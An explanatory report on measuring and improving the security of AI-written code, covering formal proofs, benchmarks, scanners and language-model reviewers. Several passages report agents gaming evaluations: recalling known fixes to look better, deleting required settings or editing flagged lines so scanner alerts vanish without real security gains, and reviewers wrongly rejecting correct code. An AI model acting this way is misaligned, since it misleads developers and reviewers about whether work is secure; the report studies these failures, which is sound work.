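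Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because Claude looked for a separate proof for each program and was allowed to fail. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of some programs for which Claude found no proof. Other programs had bugs, so the property was false until Claude fixed them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, describes hundreds of these bugs, all missed by fuzz testing. One was a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the widely used library libexpat.

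The guarantee is limited, partly because the model of the computer describes a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. Most servers and laptops use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the test programs reach. EconoTimes notes that they do not show the libraries to be free of other bugs.

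More fundamentally, a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer, unless an assertion in the test happens to check that answer. The property "never crashes" suits 123 libraries with very different purposes because hardly anyone wants software to crash, but proving that an answer is right requires a description of the right answer. One existed for zlib, a widely used data compression method, because its format is a published standard. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the standard. A company's invoicing system usually has no comparable document, so someone must write down who may see which invoice before the code can be proved to follow those rules.

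Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is writing the specification and choosing the right model. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this view, but the zlib example supports it. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into a formal language. This led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, but it did not establish that the toolkit is correct, in part because a proof about a translation applies to the original only if the translation is faithful. Anthropic and Theorem avoided that particular problem by proving properties of the compiled programs directly.

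Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and that systems with that label can still have bugs. The label is informative only if it comes with the property that was proved and the assumptions behind the proof.

A coding assistant could write the specification as well as the code and the proof. If it misinterprets the task, all three may contain the same mistake, and the proof checker will accept them. A person therefore still has to read the specification. For `get_invoice`, the specification could be one sentence saying that users can load only their own invoices, which is much easier to review than the code.

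## How often do assistants write insecure code, and can they be made to write safer code?

Most programs have no written specification to prove them against, so researchers check the security of AI-written code with static analysis, security unit tests, live exploits, or the judgment of a person or language model. These methods are quicker than proof but less certain, and two of them can give very different rates of insecure code for the same programs.

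### Four oracles

Static analysis takes few resources and works even on code that can't run, so early studies relied on it heavily. The results of two such studies are now only of historical interest. In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues used CodeQL and manual inspection and found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios were vulnerable. In 2023, Meta's CyberSecEval applied static rules to code from several models.

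A scanner can find some flaws that a test would probably miss. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) ran three scanners on C and C++ code from ten older models. One prompt asks for a program that stores a password and then clears it from memory. The compiler may remove the clearing step as unnecessary, but the program still appears to work. However, scanners don't check whether a program does its job or whether an attacker could exploit the code they flag.

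*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared static analysis with live exploits on the same code. Its benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. The two methods gave different results for 36.8% of 28,984 working programs. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the exploits broke and flagged 27% of those they did not break. These rates imply that static analysis alone would classify about 52% of the programs as insecure, while exploits would classify about 75% as insecure.

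A security unit test runs part of a program with hostile input and checks the result. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the SusVibes benchmark from tests that developers wrote when they fixed real vulnerabilities. ("Vibe coding" means letting an AI write software with little human review.) Each security test covers only the flaw its developer had in mind. It may also reject a safe solution that differs from the original fix, so the researchers reviewed every test and revised those that were too specific.

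Other tests are too easy to pass. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that many tests in an existing collection inspected the source text, so a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comment. They replaced these tests with attacks on the running program.

A live exploit attacks the program as an outsider would and checks for a harmful effect, such as a leaked file. If the exploit fails, the program may still be vulnerable to a different one. Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the exploit for 40 of their tasks, and these succeeded against 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original.

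A human or language-model judge can look for problems that no test covers, such as a missing permission check. But security experts often disagree, and language models make odd mistakes. In *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark of short programs, a model judges the test results. Farinha's *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) found two programs that had passed all of DualGauge's security tests without running properly. The judge also passed a program that, when given an enormous number, ran until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds, which was the failure the test was meant to catch.

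### Why function and security need a joint score

A program that does nothing has no flaw to exploit, so it passes every security test. Researchers therefore run functional tests, which check that the program does its job, and security tests on the same code. The combined rate is the share of programs that pass both:

combined rate = share that work × share of working programs that are secure

Suppose two assistants each write 100 programs, and no attack succeeds against a program that is broken:

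| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 27 | 20 |
| Working but vulnerable | 63 | 30 |
| Broken | 10 | 50 |
| Passes the security tests | 37% | 70% |
| Combined rate | 27% | 20% |
| Secure share of working programs | 30% | 40% |

On the security tests alone, B looks almost twice as safe as A, mainly because half of B's programs don't work. The combined rate shows that A more often delivers what the developer wanted. The last row shows how far to trust a program that already works, and B is somewhat better on that measure. Both the combined rate and the last row are useful, because an assistant can raise its combined rate just by writing more code that works.

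The functional tests must be strict enough to fail a program that refuses every request. Yu and colleagues checked this by writing such a program for each of their 145 tasks, and had to strengthen the tests for six tasks before all the programs failed.

### BaxBench

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. Its 28 scenarios include a login service, a forum and an image converter. The model must write each one in 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks.

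The model receives a specification of the requests the application must accept and the replies it should give. The benchmark runs the finished application in an isolated container and sends it ordinary requests to test whether it works. It then tries exploits that experts wrote for 13 types of weakness. For example, an exploit might request a file outside the permitted folder and check whether the application returns the contents. The tests and exploits use only the application's web interface and a few outside checks, such as looking in its database, so they work on applications written in any programming language.

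Farinha gives leaderboard scores from October 2026 for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. When the prompt did not mention security, 86.2% of the model's applications worked, and 56.1% both worked and resisted every exploit, so about 35% of the working applications were vulnerable.

The true share of insecure applications is probably higher. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write new tests and exploits for the same scenarios. The new exploits exposed flaws in more than twice as many applications as the original ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's combined rate fell from 60% to 44%, while the share of its applications that worked stayed at 81%. The researchers examined all 71 new security tests and found only one unsound, so most of the extra flaws are probably real. On ten new, larger scenarios, the same model's combined rate was 25%.

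Letting a model work as an agent did not reliably help. Von Arx and colleagues told two agents to test the security of their own code, and compared them with the same models answering once after a general security reminder. On the original tests, the share of applications that both worked and were secure fell from 70% to 54% for Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5 it rose from 52% to 59%, but only because more applications worked; the share of working applications that were secure fell from 91% to 80%. *DualGauge* also found that agent software did not reliably help, though its short tasks had no surrounding project for an agent to explore.

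### Agents in existing projects

Much of an assistant's work is adding to existing code. SusVibes, CASE-Bench and Wu and colleagues' LSCBench all test this by removing code from a real project at a place where developers once introduced a vulnerability. The model must write a replacement from a description that doesn't mention security. SusVibes has 186 such tasks, all in Python. LSCBench covers seven languages and turns each of its 150 vulnerabilities into three tasks, which ask for a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project.

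Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, runs a similar test, except that it tells the agents to follow security best practices, according to its *Claude Fable 5, take two*. The company's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* gives results for a more recent model than the academic studies tested. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Benchmark | System | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
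|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 56% | 65% |
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 12% | 21% |
| CASE-Bench | Average of six models, shown one file | 57% | 13% | 22% |
| LSCBench | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 25% | 28% |
| Endor Labs | Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87% | 37% | 43% |

In LSCBench, the six agents produced code that was both working and secure for 16.4% to 25.1% of the tasks, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. At least one agent succeeded on 44% of the tasks, so a second model might catch some of the first one's mistakes, but all six failed on the rest.

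These percentages don't measure how often ordinary AI-written code is insecure. Researchers chose the tasks in the last four rows because someone had already made a security mistake there, and LSCBench favoured large projects with complicated fixes. They also don't show that agents write less secure code than people. The original, vulnerable human code would have a combined rate of zero on the academic benchmarks, because each task's security tests had to fail on it.

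In LSCBench, the average combined rate varied widely by type of flaw. It was 34% for tasks involving memory safety, 24% for injection, 18% for access control and under 1% for information exposure. Good programmers routinely check the size of a buffer, but deciding which data a reply may reveal requires a rule that the task description did not contain.

Agents also missed flaws that needed no such rule. In one task, Kimi K3 had to write code to import an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it read the files with a function that lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates, and it failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the function and passed.

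Remembering a project from training data can also distort a model's score. In Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning*, the most common confirmed form of cheating was recalling the known fix, which makes an agent look better at security than it is. Memory can also lower a score, as Wu and colleagues found when they examined 120 failures in LSCBench. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code, including the vulnerability. Fable 5 lost some further attempts because Anthropic's safeguards blocked them.

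### Asking for safer code

The simplest way to get safer code is to ask for it. The table shows how this changed the results in three benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | Added to the prompt | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | General reminder | 86% → 85% | 56% → 66% |
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | List of the weaknesses tested | 86% → 81% | 56% → 69% |
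| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | General reminder | 89% → 88% | 25% → 46% |
| LSCBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General reminder | 74% → 70% | 18% → 19% |
| CASE-Bench, six models | General reminder | 57% → 55% | 13% → 14% |

In LSCBench, a one-sentence security reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's combined rate. Two other agents, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, gained 16 and 17 percentage points with no loss of function. These models can evidently write safer code than they do by default. Even with the reminder, more than half of each agent's results failed at least one test.

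The same kind of help reduced working solutions more in earlier agents. In SusVibes, asking agents to identify the likely weakness, or telling them what it was, improved security but lowered the share of working solutions by about 7 percentage points.

The gain in CASE-Bench was probably small because many of its tasks depend on a rule found elsewhere in the project, which a reminder to be careful doesn't supply. For example, a page in OpenEMR, a medical records system, once let any logged-in user change a patient's record. The correct permission check appeared only in a different file. When models received general security advice, some checked only that the user was logged in, while others required administrator rights, which locked out ordinary clinicians. Only one of 18 attempts both worked and was secure. When Yu and colleagues supplied the code containing the rule, 12 of 18 succeeded.

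Across all the tasks, supplying the relevant security code nearly doubled the combined rate, from 12.6% to 24.8%. An agent could look for this code itself, but the agents in the study read it in only 27% to 36% of runs, and just 9% of their searches named a security concept. On tasks where the project also contained a similar piece of insecure code, including that code in what the model was given raised the share of working but vulnerable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even though the model was also given the correct safeguard.

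Developers can instead state the security requirements. Farinha built a tool that selects written requirements for each task, and tested it with Opus 4.5 on BaxBench's 28 scenarios in one framework. The share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% to 86%, but fewer applications worked, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

Some of that loss came from the functional tests. In four of the six tasks that the model failed only when given the requirements, its code was stricter than the tests allowed for. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used one with five. A combined rate can therefore understate an improvement in security if the functional tests rely on insecure practices. The experiment was small, and Farinha was testing a tool he had designed.

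### Training and decoding

Researchers have also tried to make models write safer code even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. SVEN, which Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of programs, one from before a security fix and one from after. It trains a short prefix, a set of numbers that steers the model as extra text in the prompt would, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training focuses on the code that the fix changed and discourages changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere. SVEN raised the share of secure code written by a model with 2.7 billion parameters from 59% to 92%.

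SafeCoder, from 2024, fine-tunes a model on examples of secure and insecure code mixed with ordinary training examples, to make the model write safer code without getting worse at programming. But von Arx and colleagues point out that its evaluation, like that of Pearce and colleagues, measured security and correctness on separate tasks. A model could do well on both sets of tasks without often writing a program that was both secure and correct.

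Constrained decoding steers a model's output as it writes code. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoder can rule out tokens that would call a dangerous function, or favour outputs that contain a required safety check. The method needs no extra training, but someone has to know which constraints suit the task.

The gains from SVEN's approach shrank when other researchers tested security and function together. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024), Yanjun Fu, Ethan Baker and Yizheng Chen found that prefix training made code more secure but less likely to work. Constrained decoding did better on their joint test, though they were evaluating their own method. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025), Shih-Chieh Dai, Jun Xu and Guanhong Tao found that the techniques they tested often avoided a flaw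 by leaving out the vulnerable lines or writing code unrelated to the task. Many of the techniques made the model worse when security and function were measured together.

These experiments mostly used models far weaker than current agents, so they are weak evidence of what similar training could achieve today. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a more recent method, in which the model that wrote the code also attacks it and returns evidence of any confirmed problem for repair, for up to five rounds. On SusVibes, this improved security in every reported configuration and largely preserved function. Because SusVibes tests security and function together, this is stronger evidence than the original results for SafeCoder, though it still comes from the method's developers.

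### Flaws in real repositories

Benchmarks can't show how many flaws survive human review and reach real projects. This is hard to measure because code is rarely labelled with who or what wrote it. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot Generated Code in GitHub* (2023), Yujia Fu and colleagues collected 435 pieces of code that developers of public projects had identified as Copilot's work, and found security weaknesses in 35.8% of them.

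That is good evidence that weak AI-written code reached public repositories, but not that attackers could exploit it. The code came from early versions of Copilot, and developers who label its output may not be typical. The study also had no matching sample of human code, which has many weaknesses too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) is better designed to compare the two, because it uses pull requests from five coding agents and from humans in the same repositories.

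Controlled experiments have compared programmers working with and without an assistant, but the main ones used early assistants, and their results partly conflict. Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program in C and found at most a small increase in serious security bugs among those with an assistant. In both experiments, the assistants suggested code for a person to accept or edit, so the results may not apply to agents that write a whole pull request on their own.

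## How much insecure code do scanners catch, and does acting on their alerts help?

When an agent writes a pull request on its own, a code scanner may be the first check for security flaws. Some scanners only compare code with known bad patterns, while others trace how data moves through a program.

### From text patterns to data flow

Bandit, a free scanner for Python, turns a program into a syntax tree, which records the code's structure, and runs small checks on the tree. Semgrep uses rules that look much like the code they match, and each rule is linked to a CWE number. For example, a rule might flag any database call whose argument joins pieces of text, as in the earlier `find_orders` function.

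A rule like this is fast, but it flags the function even when `name` comes from a fixed list inside the program. It can also miss the same flaw when the code has a different layout:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The program now joins the text on one line and sends it to the database on the next, so a rule that checks only the database call triggers no alert.

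CodeQL can handle both cases because it traces data. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains that CodeQL converts source code into a database that records, among other things, how values pass between parts of the program. Each check is a query on that database. A query for SQL injection needs a list of sources, where outsiders' input enters the program, and a list of sinks, where that input could do damage. It reports any path from a source to a sink that doesn't include a step known to make the value safe. This technique, called taint analysis, can follow a value through many functions.

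The lists also cause errors. If a project receives data through an unusual library that isn't on the list of sources, the query misses the flaw. It raises a false alarm if the project cleans its input with a custom function that the query doesn't recognise. Lunghi and colleagues point out that even mature taint analysers make both kinds of mistake for this reason.

A scanner also finds only the types of weakness it has rules for. CodeQL covered only some of the weaknesses studied in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, which used language models to look for the rest.

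### CodeShield's two layers

Meta's CodeShield checks code as a model produces it and can block insecure code before the user receives it. To do this quickly, it gives up some depth of analysis. Its rules come from the Insecure Code Detector. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes about 189 of these rules, covering 50 types of weakness. Some are Semgrep rules and others are simple text patterns. The rules also work on unfinished code, whereas CodeQL needs C and C++ code to compile.

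Wan and colleagues report that CodeShield scans code in two layers. The first looks for suspicious patterns and finishes within 60 milliseconds. Only code that it flags goes to the second, a more thorough analysis that takes about 300 milliseconds. About 90% of checks need only the first layer. The second layer can't find anything that the first one missed, which is also true of Claude Code's two-stage action classifier.

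Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 pieces of model-written code by hand in each programming language to measure the detector's accuracy. The detector caught 79% of the insecure code (recall), and 96% of the code it flagged was insecure (precision).

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The choice of test cases also favoured the detector. The researchers ran it on open-source code to find insecure lines, then prompted models to write code with the same purpose as those lines, so every test was built around a weakness that the detector had a rule for. Other weaknesses could appear only by accident, so the detector's recall on all the flaws in a model's code was probably well below 79%. It also looks for risky coding practices rather than exploitable vulnerabilities, which makes high precision easier to reach.

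CodeShield's coverage was narrow in Shahid and colleagues' study. It had 23 rules for C and C++. In code from ten older models, it found three types of weakness, while CodeQL found 37 types. In GPT-3.5's code, CodeShield flagged 7% of the files and CodeQL flagged 33%.

Nobody checked by hand which of these alerts were right, so the numbers don't measure recall. They also exaggerate CodeQL's lead, because CodeQL seems to have listed the same alert under several CWE numbers. Its counts for four related file-path weaknesses are identical for every model.

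### What GitHub scans

GitHub runs the slower, deeper kind of scan after the agent has written the code. The scans began with Copilot's code in October 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), and now also cover code from Claude and Codex agents. A language model also reviews Copilot's code.

GitHub checks new libraries only for known malware and vulnerabilities rated high or critical, so a library whose worst known flaw is rated medium passes. Administrators can also turn off individual checks, for example if CodeQL takes too long on a large project.

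GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026) reports that running the checks in parallel cut validation time by a fifth. It doesn't report how many flaws the checks catch or how many of their alerts are wrong. Independent tests of CodeQL are better evidence on both.

### Scanners against human reviewers

Firouzi and Ghafari compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human reviewers' labels on 1,080 Python programs. GPT-4o wrote the programs for 108 tasks, criticising and revising its own code each time. Each task targeted one type of weakness. The reviewers looked only for that type and found it in 39% of the programs.

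| Scanner | Programs passed as secure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 80% | 34% | 67% |
| Both scanners flag the program | – | 30% | 76% |

Semgrep judged only 65% of individual programs correctly, even though it passed 60% of them and 61% were in fact secure. The published rates imply that it missed roughly 200 insecure programs and wrongly flagged roughly 200 secure ones, so these errors cancelled out in the total. A study that used Semgrep to measure how often a model writes insecure code could therefore get the right answer by luck. It could also get a comparison between two models badly wrong if one of them happened to write flaws that Semgrep can find.

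CodeQL classified 61% of programs correctly, the same share as a scanner that never raised an alert. Its recall and precision imply an accuracy of about 68%, so the paper may have counted matches more strictly. Either figure understates CodeQL's usefulness, because 67% of the programs it flagged were insecure, compared with 39% of all programs. Its main weakness was missing two-thirds of the flaws.

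Running both scanners helped only a little, because Semgrep caught nearly every flaw that CodeQL did. Based on the published rates, the two together found about 58% of the insecure programs, only 4 percentage points more than Semgrep alone. Requiring both to agree raised precision to 76% but let 70% of the flaws through.

Both scanners missed a flaw in a program that was meant to redirect visitors only to pages on a trusted website. The program checked the address against a text pattern, but an address can match such a pattern and still lead elsewhere. Recognising that this check is inadequate requires knowledge of how browsers read addresses. GPT-4o repeatedly offered the code as secure, but fixed it once the researchers mentioned the type of risk.

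Some of the false alarms may have been real flaws of another type, since the reviewers looked for only one weakness per program. The misses are harder to dismiss, because *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) also found that three scanners, including CodeQL, missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of 44 samples that the researchers checked by hand.

### Do alerts beat chance?

If 60% of programs are insecure, a scanner that flags programs at random will have a precision of about 60%, so an alert is informative only if precision is higher than this base rate. Lunghi and colleagues tested this with Semgrep and Bandit on working programs from two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and from the newer and much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

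They chose three sets of Python tasks that suit scanners to very different degrees:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests, and many of its weaknesses have no pattern in the code that a rule could match.
- BaxBench, the set of web applications described earlier, uses live exploits. The researchers kept the 84 tasks that need a single Python file.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, which its creators selected because scanners had flagged a model's solutions. A language model decides whether each program is secure.

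| Benchmark | Model | Insecure (base rate) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen 14B | 87.3% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen 72B | 81.1% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | Qwen 72B | 61.2% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen 14B | 56.6% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen 72B | 58.0% | 61.2% | 81.0% |
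| RiskyPy | DeepSeek | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

The table leaves out the smaller Qwen model on BaxBench, because only 12 of its applications worked.

Over three runs on BaxBench, DeepSeek produced 166 working applications, of which 68 were exploitable. The scanners flagged 57 applications, and 22 of those were exploitable, while picking 57 at random would have found 23 on average. Unflagged applications were no safer than flagged ones, since 46 of the 109 (42%) were exploitable.

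Much of this comes from the alert described earlier about accepting connections on all network addresses. BaxBench requires that setting, so the alert appears on both secure and insecure applications.

The scanners rarely raised an alert on SecEvalPlus. Of DeepSeek's 347 working programs, 215 were insecure, but the scanners flagged only 12, nine of them correctly. Even if an assistant had perfectly repaired everything the scanners found, about 96% of the insecure programs would have stayed insecure.

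In RiskyPy, the scanners caught 93.8% of DeepSeek's insecure programs, but they flagged 89.6% of all its programs. The recall is misleading on its own, because scanners that flag most programs will catch most of the insecure ones even if they can't tell them from secure ones.

These results seem worse than those of Firouzi and Ghafari, who found precision clearly above the base rate, especially for CodeQL. Lunghi and colleagues didn't test CodeQL because their main experiment required running the scanner after every line, and CodeQL is too slow for that. Their task was also harder, because their oracles had to decide whether a program was insecure in any way the test covered, while Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness. CodeQL traces data and may well do better than Semgrep and Bandit did here, but its recall of 34% in Firouzi and Ghafari's study suggests that it would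 also miss a lot of insecure code.

### Giving the alerts back to the model

An alert comes with a line number and an explanation, so it is easy to pass to the model that wrote the code. GitHub's agents do this before they finish a pull request. Lunghi and colleagues used several methods to test whether passing alerts back to the model produces safer programs.

Their own main method, Steering, runs Semgrep each time the model completes a line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and has the model continue. If the same alert appears again, the model starts the program over, because an early decision such as importing a particular library may be the cause. The software deletes part or all of a program at most five times. A second method, Comment, inserts the warning into the code as a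 comment.

In FDSP, an older method, the model works on the finished program, proposing several fixes based on the scanner's report and trying them until the alerts are gone. PromSec uses the scanner only to score repeated rewrites. As a control, the researchers included Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own code without a scanner.

The table gives DeepSeek's combined rate, the share of tasks where its program both worked and was secure. The last column compares how much text the model generated.

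| Method | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy | Output on RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 31.4% | 38.9% | 52.5% | 1× |
| Steering | 34.8% | 28.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× |
| Comment | 34.3% | 38.9% | 45.7% | 1.9× |
| FDSP | 31.2% | 2.4% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| PromSec | 29.3% | 38.1% | 44.7% | 24.1× |
| Self-Refine, no scanner | 31.2% | 37.7% | 63.5% | 18.3× |

Steering raised DeepSeek's combined rate on RiskyPy from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share of programs judged secure rose much more, from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Self-Refine did almost as well without a scanner, so much of the gain may come from giving the model another attempt at writing secure code. Steering needs far less output than Self-Refine, but its scans and restarts still made it take almost ten times as long as writing the program once.

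This result was the exception. The study compared each method with the same model without feedback, making 54 comparisons in total, including those for a version of FDSP that uses Semgrep. Only three showed a statistically significant improvement, all with DeepSeek on RiskyPy, and one of those used Self-Refine. Seven showed a significant loss. Neither Qwen model improved significantly on any benchmark, and on RiskyPy, Steering lowered the larger Qwen model's combined rate from 34.7% to 30.6%.

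The results depended a lot on how difficult the fix was. One rule asks the programmer to replace Python's standard XML parser, which reads a common data format, with a safer one. This usually means changing a line or two. DeepSeek solved the problem in 30 of 99 cases and broke the program in two cases. Another rule warns against `eval`, a function that runs text as code. Removing it often means writing a small interpreter to do the same job. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases without breaking any programs, while the larger Qwen model solved two of 63 and broke 23.

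Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because one Qwen model is five times larger than the other and did about as badly. Both are also older than DeepSeek's model, so current assistants will probably handle such repairs at least as well as it did.

### When the alert is wrong

People who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them, which leaves working code unchanged, but the models in this study tended to act on them. In 79 of the 83 cases where the alert about network addresses appeared and the original application worked, the models removed the setting that the task required, even though the prompt for Steering told them to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task.

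The application then typically accepted connections only from its own machine. Neither legitimate requests nor exploits could reach it, so it looked more secure. Steering lowered the share of DeepSeek's applications that an exploit broke from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. With FDSP, no exploit succeeded, but only 2.4% of the applications worked.

A coding agent that runs the project's tests might catch some of this damage. But if the tests ran on the same machine as the application, the agent would probably miss this fault, which would then appear only after deployment.

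The models didn't change the code after every alert. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53.4% of cases where a rule flagged fetching web addresses chosen while the program was running, which many of the tasks required. But because the instruction to put the task first worked unreliably, Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the specification before they reach the model. They also suggest, but did not test, making the model either fix each problem or use the specification to justify keeping the code.

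Better evidence should also help. In the earlier method where a model attacks its own code, it receives only confirmed problems to repair. This removes most of the false alarms, but it doesn't help with flaws the attack misses.

### Why a clean report can mislead

Many studies run a scanner on the repaired code and count the remaining alerts. Lunghi and colleagues tested the effect of scoring repairs with the same scanner that guided them. They made 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, covering four scanner-guided methods on each of three models. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12, by between 12.3 and 48.4 percentage points. When an independent judge assessed security, the gain was significant in only two.

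With Steering, for example, the share of the larger Qwen model's programs that worked and had no alerts rose from 19.2% to 44.3%, but the share that worked and were secure fell by 4.1 points in the same runs.

Alerts can disappear without the program becoming safer. About half of the alerts on RiskyPy were on programs that the judge considered secure, so removing them improved the score but not the security. A model can also change the flagged line and leave the underlying flaw, or fix one flaw in a program that has others the scanner can't detect. In 8.6% to 12.1% of Steering's interventions on RiskyPy, depending on the model, the alert disappeared and the program still worked but remained insecure.

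The independent judge is also imperfect. Its verdicts differed from each human expert's on about a quarter of programs, and random errors can hide real gains in a set of 73 tasks. But hidden gains don't easily explain why the measured combined rate fell in seven of the 12 comparisons.

The same problem affects the scans that agents run on their own pull requests. If an agent keeps editing until CodeQL raises no alerts, the final clean report is weaker evidence of security than a clean report on the first attempt. A team that wants an independent check could finish with a different scanner, ideally one whose rules overlap little with the first scanner's. Semgrep and Bandit were a poor pair in this study because they share rules for the most common patterns and their alerts rose and fell together.

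### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also review finished code for security. It doesn't need a written rule for each weakness, and it can read comments and other files to work out what the code is supposed to do. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which seven models found more security defects in code review than leading scanners did.

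*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) is a more recent comparison that also counts false alarms. It uses 26 Python web applications that people wrote with deliberate flaws, for teaching or hacking contests. Pellew and Raza labelled 676 vulnerabilities by hand. They also labelled 120 traps, places where safe code looks dangerous. The language models worked as agents that could search the files and run commands. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

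| System | Recall | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 80.9% | 38.8% | about 860 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 78.5% | about 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.1% | 77.4% | about 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 26.3% | 92.7% | about 15 |
| Semgrep | 17.5% | 20.5% | about 460 |
| Snyk Code | 16.7% | 28.2% | about 290 |
| SonarQube | 6.5% | 61.1% | about 30 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found nearly three times as many flaws as Semgrep and raised a fifth as many false alarms. No change to Semgrep's threshold could produce both improvements, so the model must have been better at telling dangerous code from safe code. The language models' advantage was especially large for SQL injection, where they found 95% of the flaws and rule-based scanners found 32%.

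Pellew and Raza disclose that they work for the company that makes Kolega.Dev, the top-ranked system. Their ranking gives recall nine times the weight of precision, which favors a product that finds many flaws but raises many false alarms. With equal weights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first and Kolega.Dev sixth. The comparison between general models and ordinary scanners doesn't depend on the weights, and the company has less of a stake in it.

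Other features of the test probably favoured the language models. The applications are public, so the models may have seen them, and perhaps explanations of their flaws, in training. The scanners ran on their default settings, and CodeQL was not tested. However, an alert about a real but unlabelled flaw counted as a false alarm, which would penalise any system that found one.

Precision would also be much lower on ordinary code. These applications have about one labelled flaw for every 30 lines. If flaws were 100 times rarer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the same number of false alarms, its precision would fall from 78.5% to under 4%. The false alarms might become rarer too, but this test can't show whether they would.

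Reviewers built on language models are also less dependable than ordinary scanners. Claude Opus 4.6 returned results for only 19 of the 26 applications, and Sonnet 4.6 for 23. Reviewing 100,000 lines cost $83 with Sonnet 4.6 and $11 with Kimi K2.5, which found 45% of the flaws. Newer models have replaced most of those tested in March 2026, so the rates may be out of date.

### How often models reject good code

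False alarms also depend on what the reviewer is asked to do. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had six language models judge whether programs were correct, a broader question than whether they are secure. When asked only for a verdict, the models wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs. That rate rose to 14.0% when they also had to explain the verdict, and to 16.0% with the fullest prompt. Having to describe a problem may make a model more inclined to find one. The models wrongly accepted about 1% of faulty programs either way.

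Even these rates depend on the labels. The study repeats an earlier one, which reported false rejection rates of 41.9% for the shortest prompts and 60.7% for the fullest. Many of the programs counted as wrongly rejected had real defects. In a further analysis, the new study's own rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. A reviewer's high false-alarm rate may therefore partly reflect real mistakes that the test's creators missed.

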